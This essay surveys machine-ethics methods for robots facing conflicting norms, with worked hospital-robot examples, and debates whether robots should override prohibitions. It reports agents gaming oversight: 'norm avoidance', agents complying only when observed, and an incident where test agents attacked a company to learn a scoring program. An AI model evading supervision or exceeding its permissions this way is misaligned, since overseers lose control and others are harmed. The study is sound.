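In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't always follow this norm, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It sometimes suspends the norm to recharge, since a dead battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

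Next, the robot finds a puddle, and vacuuming it up would damage the robot. The puddle evaporates in three steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room if there is a mess there.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which does not go away and injures the human if they enter the room. The human has a 12.5 percent chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot but costs only 200, so the robot does it.

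Finally, the robot can warn the human about the glass, but the human is on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call has an 80 percent chance of still going on by then. The average penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

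This last decision depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995, with the same norms and weights, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the penalty for an endless violation finite, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

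Discounting could also change whether Rob gives the patient the tablet. If Rob's time steps are hours and γ is 0.99, the penalty for three hours of pain is 11.88 points instead of 12, which hardly matters. But if the steps are minutes and the programmer leaves γ at 0.99, the penalty falls to about 5.6 points, and Rob would withhold the tablet even if it were certain to be harmless.

The robot's weights for cleaning, damage to itself and injury to people work much like a strict ranking when outcomes are certain, but not when they are risks. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for violating a norm forever is 100 times its weight. Damage has 200 times the weight of cleaning, so no amount of mess can outweigh a single step of damage. A certain injury to a person likewise outweighs endless damage to the robot. But a 0.4 percent chance of injuring someone carries an expected penalty of only 160 points,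 less than the penalty for one step of damage, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid damaging itself once. A designer who set the weight for injury at 40,000 to mean "far more important than the robot" may not have intended this.

The method needs the probability of every outcome of each action. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each added norm doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend them. Four norms give 16 combinations for each action, and twenty give more than a million. The program does most of this work in advance, but a norm that a nurse adds later would require a new computation.

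### Ranked values and the blood-delivery robot

Some designers may not want to assign a numerical weight to an injury. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, rank values instead. The software first compares two plans on the top-ranked values and picks the plan that does better. It moves on to the second rank only if the plans tie, and so on down the ranks. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

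A number called the degree of morality determines where the robot's own goals also rank in this order. When it is 1, the goals come before all values, when it is 2, they come after the first rank of values, and so on.

The example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or it can use a loud air-horn:

| | Ask and wait | Use the air-horn |
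|---|---|---|
| Is it dangerous? | No | Only near the operating theatre |
| Does it annoy people? | No | Yes |
| Does the blood arrive without delay? | No | Yes |

The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. On an ordinary delivery, the robot's level is 3, so its goal of arriving without delay comes after both values. Far from the theatre, both plans are safe, but the horn annoys people, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery to a surgery, somebody lowers the level to 2. Arriving on time now matters more than not annoying people, so the robot uses the horn. Near the theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because safety still comes first. Grandi and colleagues would not let this robot use level 1, which would put the delivery before safety.

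Describing the urgent case as a lower degree of morality is odd, because the robot uses the horn to get blood to a patient on the operating table, which is a moral reason as well as a goal. A designer could make "patients get blood in time" a value, but would then have to rank it above or below the ban on dangerous actions. Near the operating theatre, the better choice depends on how likely the horn is to startle a surgeon and how long the patient can wait. The ranking cannot take this into account, since Grandi and colleagues assume that the effects of every action are certain.

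The bedside case has the same problem. If the ban on giving medication without permission ranks highest, Rob never overrides it, whether the patient would be in pain for three hours or three hundred. If relieving pain ranks highest, Rob gives the tablet even if there is a 50 percent chance of a bad reaction. If the designer ranks "no drug reactions" above both, and this value rules out any risk, however small, Rob can never give a drug whose safety is uncertain. A value like "no drug with a risk above 1 percent" would work better, but it brings back the numbers that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

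Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans within a rank. The first treats one plan as better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more, which leaves many plans incomparable. The second compares the number of values each plan satisfies. They also show why both methods need ranks. If a robot has one value against killing a person and another against leaving a door open, and it can only avoid killing the person by leaving the door open, either choice satisfies one value and violates the other, so the choices are tied without ranks.

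Ranks are easy to explain because a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. They are less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to some degree, such as relieving pain, where a robot that relieves most of the pain has done much better than one that relieves none.

Comparing two given plans is fast, but finding the best plan is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that even determining whether the robot's values conflict is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Ordinary planning is no easier, but a robot in a hospital corridor may have to settle for a good plan instead of the best one. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tested their method on robots.

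Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, rank the plans available to an agent, such as the software that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent prefers a plan that breaks no ethical principle. If every plan breaks one, it picks the least unethical, comparing plans first by the gravest principle each one breaks. The researchers used model checking, which examines all the possible runs of a program, to verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs. This verification doesn't cover whether the ranking itself is right, which somebody still has to decide.

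*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) adapts ranking to self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule measures how badly the car's path would break it. The order may leave some pairs of rules unranked so that a particular country or company can rank them later. A lower rule cannot outweigh a higher one, so if keeping away from cyclists ranks above staying in the lane, the car would cross the line to gain one more centimetre of space. The designer can prevent this by writing the cyclist rule so that any distance above, say, two metres counts as no violation.

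### Counting broken rules

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a method that uses neither weights nor ranks when an agent has no permitted action. The agent learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, which means it tried out actions and came to prefer those that brought rewards. In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points after eating a special pellet. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts.

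Before each move, a program called the normative supervisor removes all the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the one it likes best from those that remain. If none remain, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each available action, it does the following:

1. It adds the assumption that the agent ought to take this action.
2. It runs a theorem prover, which works out which rules apply and which are defeated because they conflict with the assumption.
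3. It gives the action a score, the number of rules that apply minus the number of rules that are defeated.

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, it chooses among them using what it learned about winning the game. For example, when Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts and has to eat one, the agent uses that training to choose which.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues trace this idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The researchers tested the supervisor in 1,000 games with an agent that had learned to eat ghosts. The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from about 0.87 of each color to about 0.02. The agent still won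 almost as many games, 90.7 percent compared with 90.9 percent, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mainly because it got fewer points for eating ghosts.

The score takes little time to compute, but it counts every rule equally. Suppose Rob has only two rules, the ban on giving the drug and the duty to relieve pain. Giving the drug satisfies one and breaks the other, and so does withholding it. The score is 0 in both cases, so Rob's training determines the choice. If the hospital adds a second ban, on giving opioids without permission, and the tablet is an opioid, withholding scores two points higher. But the second ban only repeats part of the first, so nothing morally important has changed. The designer can settle a direct conflict between two rules by telling the theorem prover which is superior, but the score itself does not measure how serious a violation is.

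The supervisor also records each violation, which designers can use to prevent conflicts. In a "vegetarian" version, where only the blue ghost is off limits, Neufeld and colleagues found from the records that Pac-Man could be unable to comply at four places in the maze. They added a norm to keep it away from danger there. In 100 games, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from about one to none, too small a difference to prove that the new norm worked. Pac-Man also won 87 games instead of 94.

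Another way to prevent conflicts is to teach the agent about the norms during training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, had the supervisor penalise the agent for every forbidden action while it was learning. The results come from a much smaller maze with a single ghost:

| Penalties in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
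|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

On its own, the supervisor stopped the agent from eating the ghost but made it much worse at the game. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that finds out a road is private only when it reaches the entrance and has to turn back. An agent that learned about the norms in training did better because it had learned a different way to play. A care robot that first learns of a prohibition when its executive blocks an action would have the same problem as the car.

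This method gives every violation the same penalty. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which behavior counts as ethical. Making the penalty ten times larger multiplies every total by ten, so the same behavior still has the smallest total. The designer therefore does not have to choose a number, but because the penalty is uniform, a grave violation counts no more than a trivial one.

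An agent also gets no penalty for breaking a norm if a stronger norm required it. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. There is no reason to punish the parent, but the case is different if the agent caused the conflict. Suppose Rob could have asked for permission the evening before, when the patient was already unwell and the connection still worked. A designer might then want to penalize the override, so that the robot learns to ask earlier.

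*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead has the agent minimise its penalties for violating norms, and reports that this handles exceptions and duties that arise only after a violation. In the 2026 thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advisors representing different stakeholders supervise a learning agent and argue about whether a norm applies. The thesis also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to get around its norms, for instance by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. If Rob may override the ban whenever the supervisor doesn't answer, it could learn to call when the supervisor is asleep.

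### Testing a plan without ranking violations

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, take several principles from moral philosophy and turn each into a test that a plan passes or fails. The designer gives every action and every fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad and positive if it is good. The tests include:

- Deontology: no action in the plan has a negative number.
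- Utilitarianism: the facts at the end of the plan add up to at least as much as in any other state that the agent could have reached.
- Do no harm: every bad fact at the end would still be there if the agent had left out any of its actions.
- The Asimovian principle: for every bad fact at the end, no other plan would have avoided it.

They apply these tests to two thought experiments. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, each death counts as −1 and each survivor as +1, so acting scores 4 and doing nothing scores −4. Pulling the lever is a neutral action, but pushing the man is bad in itself.

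| | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Pass | Fail |
| Utilitarianism | Pass | Pass |
| Do no harm | Fail | Fail |
| Asimovian principle | Fail | Fail |

Doing nothing passes the do-no-harm test because the agent did not cause the five deaths, but it fails the Asimovian test because the agent could have prevented them. No plan passes the Asimovian test in either case, so a robot that used only this test would have a prohibition dilemma.

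The principle of double effect is more complicated. It has five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends something good.
3. The agent intends nothing bad.
4. Nothing bad is a means to the agent's goal.
5. The good effects outweigh the bad ones.

For the fourth condition, Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means to a goal if the plan would not have reached the goal had one or more of its actions not produced that fact. In their example, a robot announces that tea is ready, which makes Bob and Alice want tea, and then serves them both. If the announcement had not made Bob want tea, Alice would still have got hers, so Bob's wanting tea is a means to serving Bob but not to serving Alice.

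Under this definition, the death of the man on the other track is not a means to saving the five, because they would survive even if the trolley left him unharmed. Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. The big man's fall onto the track is a means, because without it the trolley would kill the five. Pushing him also fails the first condition.

For Rob, the result depends on how the designer describes the ban. If giving the drug without permission is a bad action, it fails the first condition, and no amount of pain can justify it. DIARC's list contains forbidden actions, so this is the more natural translation. But the designer could instead describe "the robot has bypassed the supervisor" as a bad fact. Bypassing the supervisor is not a means to relieving the pain, because the tablet would work just as well with permission. Rob can then give the tablet if the relief outweighs the violation.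 With the numbers from the bedside case and no risk of a reaction, the relief adds 12 points and the violation subtracts 10, so the override passes.

The tests also cover only facts that are true when the plan ends. If the patient was in pain for three hours but the pain has stopped by then, the total doesn't count it, and withholding the tablet seems to do no harm. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the designer to include such facts, for example by adding "the patient was in pain for three hours" to the description of the final state.

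### Simulating the outcomes

These methods rely on a description of what each action leads to. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) instead describes a small wheeled robot that predicts outcomes with a simulator while it moves. The robot repeatedly simulates each of its possible next movements, together with the path of a second robot that stands in for a person, and scores how safe each outcome is for both robots.

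The researchers marked part of the floor as a hole. On its own, the robot steered around it. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route to intercept the stand-in, risking a collision it would otherwise avoid. A rule that always put the robot's own safety first would have prevented it from intervening.

The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time. The robot sometimes saved one of them, and occasionally both. In 14 of 33 runs it saved neither, because it kept switching between them. Small movements changed the simulated outcomes, and the robot chose again each time.

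*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) uses the same approach with humanoid robots. A separate software layer simulates the robot's possible actions and evaluates them before the robot acts.

Rob could waver in the same way. The two options at the bedside differ by only 2 points, so a slight change in the estimated risk could make Rob fetch the tablet, put it back and fetch it again. A designer could require the robot to keep to a decision unless new information changes the balance by more than a set amount. Simulation would help less with estimating the risk, because predicting an allergic reaction requires medical knowledge about the patient, whereas a robot can predict where a person will walk from their speed and direction.

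### Comparing the methods

Three of the methods, one each for weighing, ranking and counting violations, compare as follows:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Can many small violations outweigh a grave one? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted norms (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | A weight for each norm, a discount factor and all the probabilities | Yes, unless the weights are far enough apart | Exponential in the number of norms |
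| Ranked values (Grandi and colleagues) | A ranking, and a level for the robot's goals | Not if the grave one has a higher rank | Low for comparing two plans, high for finding the best |
| Counting rules (Neufeld and colleagues) | A list of rules | Yes, two trivial rules outweigh one serious rule | Low, one run of the theorem prover for each action |

The right answer in the third column is not obvious. Most people would let a robot interrupt any number of phone calls to prevent one death, which favors a ranking. But under a ranking with the ban on top, the robot would let a patient suffer for days rather than give one unauthorized tablet, which favors weights. A designer could combine the two by ranking a few grave harms above everything else and weighing the rest. Serious injury would then belong to the first group and the ban on giving medication to the second. The robot would still need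 a threshold for acceptable risk of injury.

None of these methods determines the weights or the ranking by itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could learn norms from instructions or from watching others, but in their tests they chose the weights themselves. A hospital could instead infer the weights from the decisions of experienced nurses. If the nurses would give a harmless tablet without permission to spare a patient three hours of pain but not two, and each hour of pain carries a penalty of 4 points, then the penalty for the violation is between 8 and 12 points.

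This range is still too wide for the bedside case. Rob could accept a 2 percent risk of a reaction at 8 points, but no risk at 12. The nurses may also disagree with each other, or answer differently when a robot bypasses the supervisor. A supervisor who reviews the same cases might rate being bypassed as much worse than the nurses do, so the hospital would first have to decide whose judgment the robot should follow.

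## Whether a robot should be allowed to override a prohibition

A hospital can choose a method for weighing violations and still refuse to let its robots act on the result. It could leave the moral reasoner out of the software, and a robot that found no permitted alternative would then always let its script fail. The case against such a policy has three premises:

1. Nobody can write a list of prohibitions that fits every situation, so the list will sometimes forbid the right action.
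2. In some of those situations, failing the task does serious harm.
3. A person in the robot's place would sometimes be right to break the rule.

Even if all three are true, whether robots should have an override also depends on how reliably a robot can tell these situations from the far more common ones in which the rule is right.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Scheutz argues that robots will work in an "open" world, where they will meet people and events that no designer anticipated. In one of his examples, a warehouse delivery robot follows a rule meant to prevent collisions and stops suddenly when it detects a worker nearby. The stop causes a collision because the worker was about to dash past and runs into the robot.

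*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates should sometimes disobey people, but within clear limits. One suggested limit is that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions. The paper also describes nurses who walk up to delivery robots to collect medication, and patients who touch a robot while taking a selfie. A robot that treated every contact as a collision would back away from both.

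These examples show that lists will sometimes be wrong, but the designers who write them also have to write the moral reasoner. If they did not foresee a situation when they wrote the list, they could not test the reasoner on it either. A robot that wrongly obeys a ban at least fails predictably. It stops, and somebody can find out why and correct the list.

A defender of overrides can reply that "severe pain is bad" holds in far more situations than "never give a tablet without permission", so a robot that reasons from general principles should cope better with surprises. The principles plausibly do still apply in unusual situations, but the robot also has to establish the facts, such as whether the white tablet in its hand is a painkiller, and that is harder in those situations.

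### Robots that can only refuse

Guide dogs learn to refuse a command that would put their handler in danger, such as one to step into the road in front of a car. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model it as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who can obey or block each one. The leader can tell whether an action leads straight to the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful.

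The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action, loses one for blocking a harmless action, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe route to the goal exists, optimal players will find it. Otherwise they are in a "safety trap", a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. The follower can then block harmful proposals forever, gaining a point each time.

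An executive with a list of forbidden actions and no moral reasoner is like this follower. If the only action that would relieve the patient's pain is on the list, the robot can comply perfectly while the patient gets no help. In the game, the leader loses nothing by waiting, because a blocked action leaves everything as it was, but a real patient suffers for as long as the robot waits. Hornig and Mirsky also warn that a follower that makes mistakes is especially dangerous in a trap. If it misses 1 percent of harmful proposals and the leader makes 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent.

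An opponent of overrides can accept all this and argue that designers should make failure less harmful. Rob's patient suffers because the robot has only one connection to one supervisor. A second connection on another network or a deputy supervisor would prevent most of these cases without requiring the robot to make a moral judgment. After a failed script, the robot could also stay with the patient and keep calling. These measures are cheap, and a hospital should take them before it considers an override. They do not help when minutes matter, such as when a patient has a severe allergic reaction, the ambulance is twenty minutes away, and the robot has an adrenaline injector it must not use.

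### Pro-social rule bending

Care workers sometimes break a rule for the good of the person they look after. In *Immune Moral Models?*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) propose pro-social rule breaking as a way to improve the ethics of AI. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur built a simulated robot that does this.

The robot follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities to help detect cognitive problems. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in, or leave to recharge its battery.

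For each option, the software checks three rules, one of which forbids entering a room after the resident has said not to. It also scores the option for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing, and for the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. Another component then looks up the three most similar cases in a collection that an experienced elder-care practitioner helped validate. This component can recommend breaking a rule if the stored opinions and the robot's "character" support it. The character is a set of priorities from 1 to 10. Ramanayake and Nallur set wellbeing to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3 each.

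They compared this robot with one that always follows the rules and one that adds up the scores. Each step of the simulation represents 30 seconds:

| Bathroom visit | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 20 minutes, nothing wrong | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
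| Resident has had three emergencies before | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

When the resident never comes out, the rule-bending robot goes in almost two hours before the utilitarian one, which could save the resident's life. But it also goes in unnecessarily during the harmless 20-minute visit. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge this mistake and attribute it to the robot's limited view of its surroundings.

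Up to step 43, the robot has the same information in both cases, so any robot that goes in at that point to rescue the resident must also walk in on them when nothing is wrong. Whether the rule is good depends on how often such a long visit is an emergency, which the simulation does not address. The run with the resident who had earlier emergencies is similar. Ramanayake and Nallur count it as a success, but they list the visit as lasting a normal 10 minutes, so the resident was apparently fine.

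A human carer would knock first, but the simulated robot has no action for knocking, so part of its dilemma comes from its short list of options. Its calculation also leaves out privacy, even though the robot makes recordings.

A more general problem with the comparison with carers is that a carer who breaks a rule answers for it afterwards and may lose their job, whereas a robot can't be held to account in this way. A carer's misjudgment also affects the people in their charge, while a faulty moral reasoner will make the same mistake in every home where it runs. Even if a hospital believes a nurse was right to break a rule, it can still refuse to write the exception into policy, because other nurses would use it in cases where they were wrong.

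It also matters whose rule the robot breaks. Rob's patient asks for the tablet, which the hospital's rule forbids Rob to give. In the bathroom case, the resident made the rule, and the robot breaks it for the resident's own good. That override needs a stronger justification, because adults are normally entitled to take risks in their own bathroom.

### Rights, thresholds and necessity

Scheutz takes the idea that rights trump utility from Ronald Dworkin, who compared rights to trumps in a card game. A government usually justifies a policy by its benefit to the community as a whole, and a right defeats that justification even if the benefit is large. Unlike the version Scheutz considers, Dworkin's view allowed exceptions. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he accepted that a government may infringe a right to protect a competing right or to prevent a catastrophe.

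On this view, the resident's right to be alone in the bathroom defeats the care home's interest in complete recordings. It is less clear what the robot should do if the resident may be dying, because their life is then at stake as well as their privacy, and the idea that rights are trumps does not determine which comes first.

Threshold deontology gives a rule for such cases. Its supporters hold that some actions are wrong even if they would do more good than harm, unless the harm of refraining reaches a threshold. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends this view, thinks we should kill or torture one innocent person rather than let a nuclear war happen.

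In the bedside calculation, giving a harmless tablet without permission carried a penalty of 10 points, and the patient's pain carried a penalty of 4 points an hour. Under ordinary weighing, Rob gives the tablet if the outage lasts longer than two and a half hours. If the ban instead has a threshold of 100 points, Rob withholds the tablet in any outage of up to 25 hours.

Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. Rob would have to let the patient suffer through a 25-hour outage, but should give the tablet if the outage lasts a minute longer. A designer can reply that speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still useful. It is harder to decide whose harm counts towards the threshold. If the robot adds up the pain of everyone on a ward, 30 patients with an hour of pain each come to 120 points, and the robot overrides the ban although nobody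 has suffered for more than an hour.

The law has a defence for people who break a rule to prevent something worse, called necessity or "choice of evils". The details vary between countries, but the conditions usually resemble those in this table, which compares them with Scheutz and Malle's 2014 procedure:

| Legal condition | Corresponding step for the robot | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| There was no lawful alternative | Search for a permitted action or plan | The search covers only actions the software knows, and may time out |
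| The harm was imminent | None | A check on whether waiting would help |
| The harm avoided was greater than the harm done | The moral reasoner's comparison | A method for comparing them |
| The lawmaker had not already ruled out the exception | None | A record of why each action is on the list |
| The person did not carelessly create the emergency | None | A check on whether the robot could have asked earlier |

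The condition about lawmakers matters most for Rob. In 2001, the US Supreme Court refused to recognise a necessity defence for a cooperative that supplied cannabis to seriously ill patients, because Congress had already decided against a medical exception. If the hospital likewise considered what should happen when a supervisor is unreachable and kept the ban, an override would replace its decision with the robot's. The robot has a better case if the hospital never considered this situation.

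A court also judges necessity after the event, when it can hear evidence from both sides, and the person who broke the law risks the court disagreeing. The robot's moral reasoner judges the robot's own conduct in advance, with no penalty if it judges wrongly.

Some legal systems do not allow necessity as a defence for the gravest acts. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. The English court held that necessity was no defence to murder, even though all of them might otherwise have died.

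### Norms as prices

Methods that weigh violations treat a prohibition as a cost. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that this is the wrong way to represent the most serious norms. They are concerned with AI agents that developers train by rewarding and penalising behavior. In outline, the argument is:

1. Training rewards an agent for completing tasks and penalises the violations that somebody, or some monitoring program, notices.
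2. It can therefore teach "do not do X" only as "doing X costs something", which turns the norm into a price.
3. An agent will pay a price if the gain is large enough, and it learns of no price for violations that go unnoticed.
4. In use, agents mostly act unobserved, and they can meet larger gains than any in their training.
5. For some norms, no gain for the agent's task should justify a violation.
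6. Compliance with these norms should therefore not depend on what the agent chooses. The system around the agent should make the violation impossible.

Baum and colleagues compare such an agent to a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up afterwards. A penalty is enough for speed limits, because society accepts that someone in a hurry will occasionally pay the fine, but it is not enough for what they call the "prohibitive core". This includes keeping confidences, staying within granted permissions, leaving oversight mechanisms alone, and not taking irreversible actions without the required approval.

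An earlier paper, *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), concentrated on unnoticed violations. An agent that always complies and one that complies only when observed can produce identical training data. The later paper adds that a large gain can outweigh the penalty for a violation even if somebody notices every violation.

As evidence, Baum and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents in a cyber-security test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely changed what they did. Baum and colleagues note that many of the agents had impossible tasks and that most were copies of an unusually persistent model. The incident therefore shows that an agent's task can outweigh a norm, but not how often this happens.

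The executive checks Scheutz and Malle's list, which is not learned through training, before every action, whether or not anyone is watching, so the problem of unnoticed violations does not apply to the check. The moral reasoner can still let other considerations outweigh a prohibition, for example if it uses weights like those of Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot.

Baum and colleagues accept that even a serious norm can have exceptions. In their example, an AI agent handles someone's email and must keep the messages confidential. It may not disclose a message to close a deal, however profitable, because that gain should not count as a reason at all. But if a message reveals a threat to somebody's safety, forwarding it may be right, because confidentiality then gives way to the norm that protects people from serious harm.

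Baum and colleagues' distinction suggests a preliminary step for Scheutz and Malle's override test. Before comparing the violation with the failure, the moral reasoner would remove everything that matters only because the robot has a task to finish. The robot that was not allowed to photograph people in a washroom risked only an incomplete report, so it should not override the ban, however much its owner wanted the report. The patient's pain stays in the comparison because relieving it is a duty in its own right.

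One objection is that a care robot's task is usually to prevent harm, so the distinction between completing the task and preventing harm seems to disappear. A designer could answer this by asking whether a visitor in the room who had no task would have the same reason to act. A visitor would have a reason to relieve the patient's pain, but no reason to complete the report on the washroom.

The distinction is harder to apply when harm builds up slowly. One late delivery of clean sheets is only a delay, but after a week without clean sheets, patients may get infections. If the robot treats each day's delay as only a delay, it will never take the infections into account, but if it counts every possible later harm, it could justify almost any violation.

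Another objection is that making an action impossible also prevents it when it is the right thing to do. If Rob can't open the medicine cabinet, it can't steal opioids or give them to the wrong patient, but it also can't get the adrenaline injector during an allergic reaction. Baum and colleagues want a human to approve exceptions, which does not help when nobody can reach a human in time. They accept this drawback for the norms in the core.

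They also recognise that a system can reliably block an action only if it controls something the action requires, such as a tool or a permission. A lock on the cabinet works because Rob needs to open the door, but no lock can stop a robot from revealing a patient's diagnosis in conversation. Preventing that takes software that recognises confidential information, and such software makes mistakes.

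### How often an override would be right

Suppose a moral reasoner is 95 percent accurate, both when an override is warranted and when it is not, and only 1 blocked action in 1,000 warrants an override. Out of 100,000 blocked actions, 100 warrant an override, and the reasoner recommends it for 95 of them. It also wrongly recommends an override for 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 actions. The robot therefore performs 5,090 overrides, of which only about 2 percent are justified.

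In general, if b is the share of cases that warrant an override and a is the reasoner's accuracy, the share of overrides that are justified is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 1 case in 5 warrants an override, the result is about 83 percent with the same reasoner.

An override can be worth allowing even when few of its uses are justified, if the unjustified ones do little harm. At 1 case in 1,000, the robot makes about 53 unjustified overrides for each justified one. Some residents would accept 53 needless looks into the bathroom in return for being found after a fall, but hardly anyone would accept 53 wrong injections in return for one right one.

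The executive searches for a permitted alternative before it consults the reasoner, and every unwarranted case that the search resolves raises the share of warranted cases among the rest. The following table starts from 1 warranted case in 1,000. It assumes that the search never resolves a warranted case by accepting a poor substitute, such as rearranging the pillows of a patient in severe pain:

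| Unwarranted cases the search resolves | Remaining cases that warrant an override | Overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 16% |
| 99% | 9% | 66% |
| 99.6% | 20% | 83% |

A search for alternatives is unlikely to resolve 99 percent of these cases, because many blocked actions have no substitute and still do not warrant an override. The report on the washroom is one example, where the robot should simply fail. Suppose that out of 1,000 blocked actions, 900 have a permitted alternative, 99 have none but failing is acceptable, and 1 warrants an override. A perfect search would still leave 100 cases, and only 16 percent of the overrides would be justified.

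Excluding task gain as a reason to override would help with these cases. If only the task is at stake in 90 of the 99, the robot can let the task fail in those 90 without any weighing. The reasoner then has to judge only 10 cases, and 68 percent of the overrides are justified.

But those 10 are the hardest cases, so it is optimistic to assume the reasoner stays 95 percent accurate. At 80 percent accuracy, only 31 percent of the overrides would be justified. The robot could gather more information first, although Scheutz points out that this can be risky too. In his example, a military vehicle with wounded soldiers on board would have to detour into enemy territory to find out whether it could rescue another soldier.

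The 2014 procedure also consults the reasoner again each time the same action comes up. Suppose a patient asks for a forbidden tablet ten times. If the reasoner's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly allows the tablet at least once is 40 percent. Errors about the same patient will often repeat, which lowers this figure, but patients can learn what to say. Once a patient discovers that the word "excruciating" gets them a tablet, more of the requests that reach the reasoner will be unwarranted. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey to get past its safeguards, and suggests a second layer of protection against this.

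Measuring a reasoner's accuracy before use gives only part of the answer. *When to Make Exceptions* presents MoralExceptQA, a set of test questions for language models about cases in which breaking a rule may be permissible. Such a test can measure how well a model's answers match people's judgments, but not how often exceptions occur in a hospital, because the researchers picked the cases for being possible exceptions.

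### Who decides

Mirsky describes disobedience at six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. A guide dog that refuses to step into traffic is at level 2. At level 4, a system breaks the constraints on its own behavior. For instance, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to move explosives away from a fire, or a self-driving car might exceed the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis.

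Overriding a prohibition is level 4 disobedience, and examples from level 2 give it little support. A guide dog's disobedience at level 2 keeps the handler on the pavement, able to try again, whereas a robot that overrides a ban does something the ban was meant to prevent. Mirsky wrote in 2025 that level 4 disobedience was uncommon in existing systems because it needs a kind of deliberation that they could not yet perform.

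Mirsky's account of that deliberation has five steps. The agent keeps a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interprets the handler's instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks the plan against the goal, and then mediates. Mediation can mean overriding the instruction, proposing another plan, or asking a question. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, propose the same framework for a robot in an elderly care home. Mirsky also recommends that human designers keep control of the thresholds at which a robot acts on its own.

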